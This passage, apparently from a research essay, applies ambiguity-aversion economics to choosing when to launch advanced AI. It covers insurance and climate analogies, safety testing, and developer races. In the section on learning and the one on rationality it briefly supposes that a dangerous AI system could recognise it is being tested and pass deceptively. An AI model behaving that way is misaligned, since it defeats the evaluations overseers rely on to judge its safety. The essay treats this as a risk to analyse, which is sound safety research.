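The medical pattern has exceptions. Courbage and Peter (2021), in *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions*, find that ambiguity about a vaccine's side effects or efficacy always reduces take-up among ambiguity-averse people, but ambiguity about the chance of catching the disease can raise or reduce it. In their model, vaccination lowers that chance by a fixed amount, so a vaccinated person may still fall ill and also suffer side effects. Someone who especially dislikes that combination finds vaccination less attractive when the disease is more common, so pessimism about catching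 the disease discourages them from getting vaccinated. The launch model rules out this complication by assuming that a successful launch permanently ends the background hazard. If the hazard continued after the launch, pessimism about it would be a weaker reason to hurry.

Whether a launch planner should be ambiguity-averse is a separate question. Sevim and Felder cite the economist Marc Fleurbaey's argument that ambiguity aversion should not influence social decisions, such as whether to approve a treatment. On this view, a doctor may respect an individual patient's aversion, but a public regulator should not let anxiety about uncertainty affect its recommendations. A planner deciding for all of civilization seems more like the regulator.

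### Reducing a loss or reducing its probability

Insurance economists distinguish self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, as sprinklers do in a fire, from self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss, as safer wiring does. Waiting for safety research is self-protection against a failed launch, while preparations that would help people survive one are self-insurance.

*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) finds that when only the probability of a loss is ambiguous, ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance (reducing the size of the loss) but tends to lower self-protection (reducing its probability). Self-insurance helps most in models where the loss is likely, which are also the models with low expected utility, so the direction test implies more of it.

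Their result for self-protection is more surprising and comes from the cost of prevention. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has 100 units of wealth and might lose 50. The chance of the loss is 10 percent in one model and 30 percent in the other. Spending a little on prevention lowers that chance by the same number of percentage points in both models, so the benefit is the same. But money is worth more to someone who has suffered the loss, so spending one unit reduces expected utility by more when the loss is more likely, by about 0.013 at 30 percent compared with 0.011 at 10 percent. Prevention therefore has a lower net benefit in the worse model, and ambiguity aversion reduces spending on it.

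Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, reached the opposite conclusion about self-protection. Alary and colleagues explain that prevention in Snow's analysis lowers the probability of loss by the same proportion in every model. If effort removes a tenth of the probability, it removes 3 percentage points when the chance of loss is 30 percent but only 1 when it is 10 percent. The benefit is three times as large in the worse model, which outweighs the higher cost, so ambiguity aversion raises prevention. *Comparative ambiguity aversion and downside ambiguity aversion* cautions that Snow's results need not hold when there are more than two possible outcomes.

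The launch model has Snow's proportional form, since a year of safety work removes the same share of launch risk whether that risk is 20 or 80 percent. This matters less than it does in the insurance problem because the loss from waiting is smaller in the more dangerous model. With a hazard of 1 percent, a year of waiting removes about 1 percent of whatever chance of survival the planner has, and that chance is lower in the more dangerous model. So aversion would still lengthen the wait a little even if safety work lowered launch risk by the same number of percentage points in both models.

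Ambiguity aversion could shorten the wait if safety work succeeded mainly where the problem was already easy. Alary and colleagues find that aversion reduces self-protection, especially when effort spreads the possible probabilities further apart. In the launch model, aversion shortens the wait only if progress on the hard problem is extremely slow. Suppose launch risk is either 20 percent and falling by 20 percent a year, or 80 percent and falling much more slowly. The 80 percent case has the earlier best launch date only if its risk falls by less than about 0.27 percent a year.

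The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on when people pay for prevention. In Berger's two-period model, they pay before they face the danger. If effort cuts the probability of the danger equally across models and absolute ambiguity aversion is constant, aversion has no effect on prevention, even for a person who considers only the worst model. Neither this set-up nor the one-period version fits a launch exactly. The launch planner also makes a sacrifice for safety beforehand, but the sacrifice is a chance of losing everything rather than a known sum.

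People's choices in an experiment fit the less encouraging result. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015), participants who could not buy insurance invested less in precaution when the probability of loss was ambiguous than when they knew it. This is evidence about how people protect their money, but it doesn't settle how a planner should treat a launch.

### Working on existential risk

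Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money, have applied ambiguity aversion to a related choice between reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) and working on nearby projects with more certain benefits. Their model uses the α-maxmin rule, which takes a weighted average of a choice's worst and best expected values, with weight α on the worst.

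They compare two extreme cases. In the first, work on existential risk is sure to prevent the catastrophe but may be unnecessary. This work yields a value of 100 for certain, while the nearby project yields 1 if the catastrophe was coming and 101 if it was not. In the second, the work is necessary but may fail, so it yields either 100 or 0, while the nearby project yields 1 for certain. They conclude that an ambiguity-averse person chooses the work on existential risk in the first case and the nearby project in the second. Since they consider the second case more realistic, they see ambiguity aversion as a likely obstacle to reducing existential risk.

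The reversal is the same as in medicine, but the conclusion about the second case is weaker than it looks. If the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, work on existential risk is worth 100 × (1 − α), so the nearby project is better only if α is above 0.99. If the chance of success is at least 2 percent, work on existential risk is better at every value of α.

The model also assumes that the nearby project's value is known and that the person chooses once between two fixed options, so it leaves out the choice of when to act. Both cases apply to a launch at the same time, because it may be unnecessary if the background hazard is low, and it may also fail.

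### When both dangers are in doubt

A real planner would probably be unsure of both the launch risk and the background hazard. Suppose launch risk is 20 or 80 percent, independently of the hazard, and safety progress is 10 percent a year. The planner then has four equally weighted models. The worst always combines the 80 percent launch risk with the higher hazard.

| Possible background hazards | Neutral planner | Worst case only |
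|---|---|---|
| 0.5% or 1% | 19.8 years | 21.7 years |
| 0.2% or 1% | 22.4 years | 21.7 years |
| 0.2% or 5% | 11.1 years | 8.8 years |

The pessimist waits longer when the hazard estimates are close together, because doubt about the launch dominates, and launches sooner when they are far apart, because doubt about the hazard dominates. In between, the two effects nearly cancel, much as they did for Miao and Wang's firm that was unsure about both its revenue and its outside value.

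More aversion doesn't always shift the launch date further. With hazards of 0.2 or 5 percent, the planner with finite aversion launches after 8.5 years, slightly earlier than the worst-case planner. That planner still gives some weight to the model with a high hazard and a fairly safe launch, in which delay is especially harmful, while the worst-case planner considers only the model with a high hazard and a dangerous launch.

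## Checking the climate assumptions one by one

The direction test works for a launch date much as it does for abatement. But the climate results on the size of the effect, and the case for being ambiguity-averse at all, depend on further assumptions, several of which fail for a launch.

### Recourse

Jensen and Traeger find such a small premium partly because a government that sets its carbon price too low this year can raise it next year. An AI launch that ends in catastrophe can't be undone, so we might expect a much larger premium there.

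We can measure the effect of ambiguity by how much of the average chance of survival a planner would give up to have a single known chance instead. Take the ambiguity-averse planner from the previous section, with φ(v) = −exp(−10v), and suppose again that launch risk today is 20 or 80 percent, safety progress is 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 1 percent. The planner would give up 23 percentage points for a launch today, but only 1 point for a launch after 17 years of safety work, because the two possible launch risks would by then be much closer together. If the uncertainty is instead about the background hazard, which could be 0.2 or 5 percent, the planner would give up 10 points for a launch after 11 years. The lack of recourse therefore matters most to planners who launch early or who are unsure about the background hazard.

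Tests before the launch, as in Bostrom's testing model, restore only some recourse. In the climate example with two emissions cuts, the second cut kept the premium small, and learning which model was right made little difference. A safety test can show the planner which model is right, but it offers no equivalent of the second cut. Suppose a perfect test reveals today whether launch risk is 20 or 80 percent. Instead of launching after 17 years, the planner launches after 7.9 years if the risk is 20 percent and after 21.7 years if it is 80 percent. The chance of survival rises from 81 to 84 percent in the safer model and from 72 to 73 percent in the more dangerous one, so the gap between them widens a little.

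A perfect test ends the effect of aversion on the launch date, because it leaves only one model. A less accurate test may not reduce the effect at all. In the next table, the planner runs one test today, updates the model weights by Bayes' rule and then fixes a date. Without a test, the neutral planner waits 17.0 years and the averse planner waits 19.0.

| How often the test is right | Neutral delay after a pass | Averse delay after a pass | Neutral delay after a failure | Averse delay after a failure |
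|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.6 years | 16.0 years | 20.1 years | 20.8 years |
| 90% | 10.5 years | 14.1 years | 21.0 years | 21.3 years |
| 99% | 8.2 years | 9.8 years | 21.7 years | 21.7 years |
| Always | 7.9 years | 7.9 years | 21.7 years | 21.7 years |

For these two risk levels, the tests in Bostrom's model would be right 80 percent of the time. With such a test, the average effect of ambiguity aversion is about two years, the same as with no test. But the effect now comes mostly after a pass, because a neutral planner then largely stops worrying about the dangerous model, while an averse planner keeps giving it extra weight. The average effect falls below one year only when the test is right about 99 percent of the time.

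### Learning

Temperature records teach slowly, but the planner in Jensen and Traeger's model knows exactly how they depend on climate sensitivity and how much noise the weather adds. If χ is the effect of one degree of climate sensitivity on next year's temperature, the updating rule amounts to

1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + χ²/(variance of the weather)

Every reading therefore makes the planner more certain. Given enough years, beliefs settle on the true value.

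Safety tests are cruder, and Bostrom notes that the tests in his model can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a launch risk of 10 percent from one of 20 percent. If the true risk is 20 percent, it would take about 70 independent tests, on average, for the evidence to favor 20 percent over 10 percent by 20 to 1. His planner never gets that many tests at one level of risk, because safety work continues between tests and has cut the risk to about a tenth of its starting level by the tenth test.

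A worse problem is that nobody knows exactly how test results relate to launch risk. A dangerous system might pass because the tests miss the situations that matter, or because it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose safe systems pass 90 percent of the time. There is an even chance that dangerous ones pass just as often and an even chance that they pass only 10 percent of the time. If a system is initially as likely to be safe as dangerous, a single pass lowers the chance of danger to 36 percent. It would fall to 10 percent if the planner knew that dangerous systems passed only 10 percent of the time. Further passes help very little and can never push the chance below one third, because they do not separate safe systems from dangerous ones that pass just as often.

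With launch risks of 20 and 80 percent, an ambiguity-neutral planner would still wait 14.8 years however many tests the system passed, and an ambiguity-averse planner would wait 17.6. If they trusted the test, both would wait 7.9 years. More tests of the same kind would not help either planner much, but a different kind of test could help a lot if a system able to fool the first would probably fail it.

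The background hazard is harder still to learn about. If it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 5 percent a year, ten years without disaster lower the probability of the higher value only from 50 to 38 percent. If both values are a tenth as large, the probability falls only to 49 percent. The planner may therefore learn least about the hazard, even though doubt about it can have the larger effect on the launch date.

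### Where the candidate models come from

Climate economists take their candidate models from climate science. Millner and colleagues regard the broad principles, such as thermodynamics and the warming effect of carbon dioxide, as beyond dispute. The ambiguity is in the detailed predictions, which differ between models built on the same physics. The twenty distributions used by Millner and colleagues and the 144 climate models used by Barnett and colleagues all describe the same measurable quantities.

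AI has no such ensemble. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that climate scientists can attach probabilities to things they know how to measure, such as temperature and sea level, whereas nobody can yet list all the ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. They also cite a warning by Shevlane and colleagues that, before deployment, developers can't fully anticipate how a system will behave in a complex setting.

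They propose building the list by repeating two steps. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, then a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. American terrorism insurance already works a little like this. In 2024, a government program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, although no such attack had happened.

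In the simplest version of their mathematics, the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Some catastrophes have already happened, some are only imagined, and others nobody has thought of. An estimate based on history covers only the first kind, while writing scenarios gradually turns unimagined events into imagined ones. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under reasonable assumptions about its cost, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. They also expect it to restrain pessimism, since underwriters will give some frightening stories a very low probability.

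For a launch, we could treat each underwriting team's estimates of launch risk, background hazard and safety progress as one candidate model. That would be better than inventing numbers, but the results would depend on how hard the teams had worked. If a team finds five independent ways for a launch to fail, each with a 1 percent chance, its estimate of launch risk is 4.9 percent. If it finds five more, the estimate rises to 9.6 percent, although the actual risk hasn't changed. At a safety progress rate of 10 percent a year, each doubling of the estimated launch risk postpones a launch by nearly seven years, unless launching immediately was already best. Teams that describe only AI disasters, and leave out wars or pandemics that might happen before a launch, will therefore bias the planner toward waiting.

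Details may also make a scenario seem more credible while making it less likely. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, recall experiments in which people judged a specific event more probable than a broader event that included it. They add that people make this mistake much less often if they have a little money at stake or can consult each other. This lends some support to having underwriters set the probabilities, and Carpenter and colleagues want them to work independently of the scenario writers.

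Rules based only on the worst model are especially hard to use without an agreed ensemble, because anyone can change the policy by imagining a worse model. A planner with finite ambiguity aversion can give a far-fetched model a small weight. But Millner and colleagues stress that the smooth model doesn't determine the weights, and treat them as beliefs that researchers would have to elicit carefully from experts.

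### Two outcomes instead of gradual losses

Warming in DICE reduces consumption by a few percent, and the curvature of utility determines how much that loss matters. Millner and colleagues found that the value of abatement is more sensitive to risk aversion than to ambiguity aversion. For a launch planner who cares only about survival, risk aversion has no effect.

Let u₁ be the utility of survival and u₀ the utility of extinction. If Sₘ(T) is the chance of survival in model m, expected utility is

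EUₘ(T) = u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) × Sₘ(T)

A utility function normally expresses risk aversion by how it values outcomes between the best and the worst, but this problem has only two outcomes. Their utilities, u₀ and u₁, just fix the zero and the unit of the scale, like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. An ambiguity-neutral planner's best date is therefore the same whatever their attitude to risk, and an ambiguity-averse planner's attitudes affect the date only through the curvature of φ.

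Robust control loses its effect in the same way if the planner has just one candidate model and applies one penalty to the final outcome. The worst-case adjustment lowers the estimated chance of survival at every date, but dates with a higher chance still rank above dates with a lower one. Doubts about misspecification greatly raise research spending in the climate model of Barnett and colleagues, but they would not change this planner's launch date, which can shift only if the planner doubts which of several models is right.

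We can't copy a value for the curvature of φ from climate studies, because relative ambiguity aversion depends on where utility has its zero. Jensen and Traeger mention that when risk aversion is above 1, utility is negative and the definition of relative ambiguity aversion has to change. Suppose the chance of survival is 99 percent in one model and 90 percent in another, the models have equal weights, and relative ambiguity aversion is 10. If extinction has a utility of 0 and survival 1, the planner treats the pair as equivalent to a known 93.5 percent chance of survival. If extinction is −1 and survival 0, the figure is 90.6 percent, close to the worse model. For an ambiguity-neutral planner, the two scales would give the same result.

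The models also differ much more about an AI launch than about the climate. Jensen and Traeger find that even an ambiguity aversion of 80 changes their planner's valuation of the future by less than 0.2 percent in the states they plot, so it hardly matters for carbon prices. Suppose a planner with the same aversion considers an immediate launch whose risk is either 20 or 80 percent, with extinction assigned a value of zero. The planner values this launch like one with a known survival chance of 20.2 percent. The worst model gives 20 percent, so the planner is nearly following a worst-case rule.

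It would be better to ask the planner directly about survival, for example by asking what known chance of survival would be as good as an even gamble between a model that gives 90 percent and one that gives 50. A neutral planner would answer 70 percent. The averse planner with φ(v) = −exp(−10v) would answer 57 percent, and an answer of 60 percent would imply a coefficient of about 6 instead of 10. These are strong preferences, so the averse launch dates calculated above may assume more ambiguity aversion than most people have.

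If the planner also cares about how long or how well people live, there are more than two outcomes and risk aversion matters again, as it does in the models of Bostrom and Jones.

### Rival developers

In the climate models, one planner controls the world's emissions. Real countries decide separately, and each would like the others to make the cuts. But a country that emits too much adds only its own share to the problem, whereas the first AI developer to launch sets the date of the transition for everyone.

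That gives the most optimistic developer a lot of influence. Suppose five developers estimate today's launch risk at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 percent, and each plans to launch when its own estimate has fallen to 9.1 percent, the level that gives the best chance of survival. The first launches after 7.9 years. If the average estimate of 50 percent is right, launch risk is still 23 percent at that point. Ambiguity aversion among the other four developers would not change this.

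Competition can also make developers hurry even when they agree about the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing although reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

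We can add a rival to the launch rule. Suppose a rival launches with a yearly chance ν, at the same launch risk, and its success is worth a fraction s of what the developer's own success would be worth to that developer. The developer then launches when

p/(1 − p) = (λ + ν(1 − s))/g

The rival therefore acts like an increase in the background hazard. With λ at 1 percent, g and ν at 10 percent, s at one half and launch risk starting at 50 percent, the developer launches after 2.9 years, when the risk has fallen to 37.5 percent, while the single planner waits 17 years. Competition shortens the wait by 14 years in this example, whereas ambiguity about launch risk added only two.

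If s is 1, the developer doesn't mind who wins and follows the same rule as the planner. But it may still hurry if it distrusts its rival. If the rival's system is always twice as dangerous and ν is 5 percent, the developer launches after 11 years. Developers can't easily know how fast or careful their rivals are, and an ambiguity-averse developer will give extra weight to the models in which rivals are fast and careless. Like doubt about the background hazard, that is a reason to launch sooner. Ambiguity aversion could therefore make a race worse even if it would lead a single planner to wait.

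Doubt about the shared danger may have the opposite effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and at high levels only restraint can. The paper's construction of restraint requires that the firms do at least as well by both keeping pace with the threshold as by both racing. If profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race, and the threshold rises at half the racing speed, the yearly chance of disaster must be at least 5 percent to meet this condition. Pessimistic firms could treat a lower chance as if it were that high.

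Secrecy makes restraint harder to keep up, since a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before the other responds. Restraint also depends on what firms stand to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes private liability as a deterrent. It argues that a developer that can't put probabilities on the outcomes of misalignment can't safely ignore the risk of having to pay damages, and that the failures that would lead to extinction could also cause smaller disasters for which somebody would sue. Liability works through these smaller disasters, because no court would survive extinction.

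A government that has worked out the best release date still has to get developers to follow it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares ways to do this. In its model, a lone firm that discounts profits at 5 percent a year and closes about 40 percent of the remaining quality gap each year releases after 4.8 years. With two firms, and 60 percent of the market going to whichever releases first, the first release comes after 1.4 years. A minimum standard can correct this. A compulsory waiting period makes the problem worse, because firms announce earlier to keep their place in line and, by assumption, stop improving the system once they have announced it. If Qi is right, the government should use its calculation to set a maximum launch risk instead of a fixed delay.

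### Should a planner be ambiguity-averse?

The argument for using ambiguity aversion to guide public policy starts from the quality of the information. Savage suggested limiting his theory to "small worlds", where a person can imagine every contingency before acting. Millner and colleagues argue that when information is incomplete or inconsistent, his axioms need not be the right standard of rationality. They point out that people tend to defend Ellsberg's choices, but often change their minds about the Allais paradox, another well-known violation of the axioms, once someone explains the violation. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories for beliefs that a single set of probabilities can't express.

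Jensen and Traeger describe a more formal argument by Traeger that a planner can accept the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual basis for expected utility, and still be ambiguity-averse. Such a planner treats well-founded probabilities differently from those that deserve little confidence. The recursive smooth model fits this account.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) reply in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because they happen once. Over a series of decisions, the same preferences lead to behavior that most economists would call irrational, such as letting a sunk cost affect a decision or turning down free information.

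Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, works through their example of refusing information. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A player wins $10 if the ball drawn is yellow, and may choose either black or red as a second winning color. Red has the better worst case. Exactly 60 of the 90 balls are red or yellow, so choosing red is worth $6.67. As few as 30 may be black or yellow, so choosing black is worth $3.33 in the worst case.

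Suppose the player can find out whether the ball is yellow before choosing the second color. If it isn't, there may be no red balls, so red's worst-case value is zero, while black's is $3.33. The player would then switch from red to black, abandoning the better plan. A player who foresees this will refuse to find out whether the ball is yellow.

Siniscalchi thinks this player refuses information as a way of committing to red, not because they dislike information. A player who could commit to red in advance would have no objection to learning more. He argues that a theory of ambiguity can't allow every attitude to ambiguity while also requiring people to ignore options that are no longer available and always carry out their earlier plans. He sees the choice of which to give up as a matter of preference, on which rational people may differ.

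The same conflict arises with safety tests, but it seems to do little harm. Before running a test that is right 90 percent of the time, the averse planner would like to launch 13.1 years after a pass, but after seeing the pass, the planner prefers 14.1. Being unable to commit lowers survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the planner would still choose to run the test, which is worth about 0.6 points to this planner and 1.1 to a neutral one. So the objection is sound, but on these numbers it wouldn't be a good reason to abandon ambiguity aversion.

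Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a different explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet may have rigged the odds, so it makes sense to distrust unknown odds. People carry this habit over to experiments where nobody can cheat. On this account, ambiguity aversion is rational only when an opponent can manipulate the odds.

Under that distinction, a planner deciding when to launch would be wrong to add pessimism about an asteroid strike, because nobody manipulates its probability. But suspicion of good test results would be justified, even for critics of ambiguity aversion, because a developer eager to launch can choose flattering tests and a deceptive system can pass them. The critics would express that suspicion by giving deception a probability and then maximizing expected utility, as the neutral planner did with the test that might be fooled.

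The economist Nehring offers a third view, that a rational person facing ambiguity should look for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. These two aims can favor very different choices. In the earlier example where safety progress was either fast or extremely slow, launching immediately avoided all the ambiguity, but waiting did far better in one model and only slightly worse in the other. Waiting seems clearly better because it is robust, even though it is ambiguous.

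In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. That gap is wider for an AI launch than for the climate, where the physics is settled. It is also a problem for the ambiguity models. Millner and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out surprises, so neither it nor Savage's covers a planner who can't list what might go wrong.

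The fact that a launch happens only once is not in itself an argument for ambiguity aversion, because Savage's axioms don't depend on repetition. It does weaken the objections to ambiguity aversion that involve sequences of choices, since these apply during the years of waiting and testing before the launch but not after it.

A launch planner could use a test of rationality that Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice passes if the person who made it doesn't regret it after seeing a full analysis. A planner could probably defend waiting two extra years because of doubts about launch risk, but probably could not defend launching at once just to escape doubt about safety progress.

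| Assumption | Where it enters the climate models | Does it hold for a launch? | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The planner chooses emissions every year | Only until the launch | Ambiguity can cost much more, especially if the launch is early |
| Reliable learning | Temperature readings with known noise | Partly, since tests are coarse and may mislead | Doubt may remain after any number of passes |
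| An ensemble of models | Model weights, or the distortions open to the opponent | No | The date depends on which scenarios people think of |
| Gradual losses | The curvature of utility | Not if only survival counts | Risk aversion drops out, and φ needs its own calibration |
| One planner | A single choice of world emissions | No | The first developer sets the date, probably too early |
| Aversion as a norm | The curvature of φ, or the penalty ξ | Disputed, as it is for the climate | The neutral planner's date applies |
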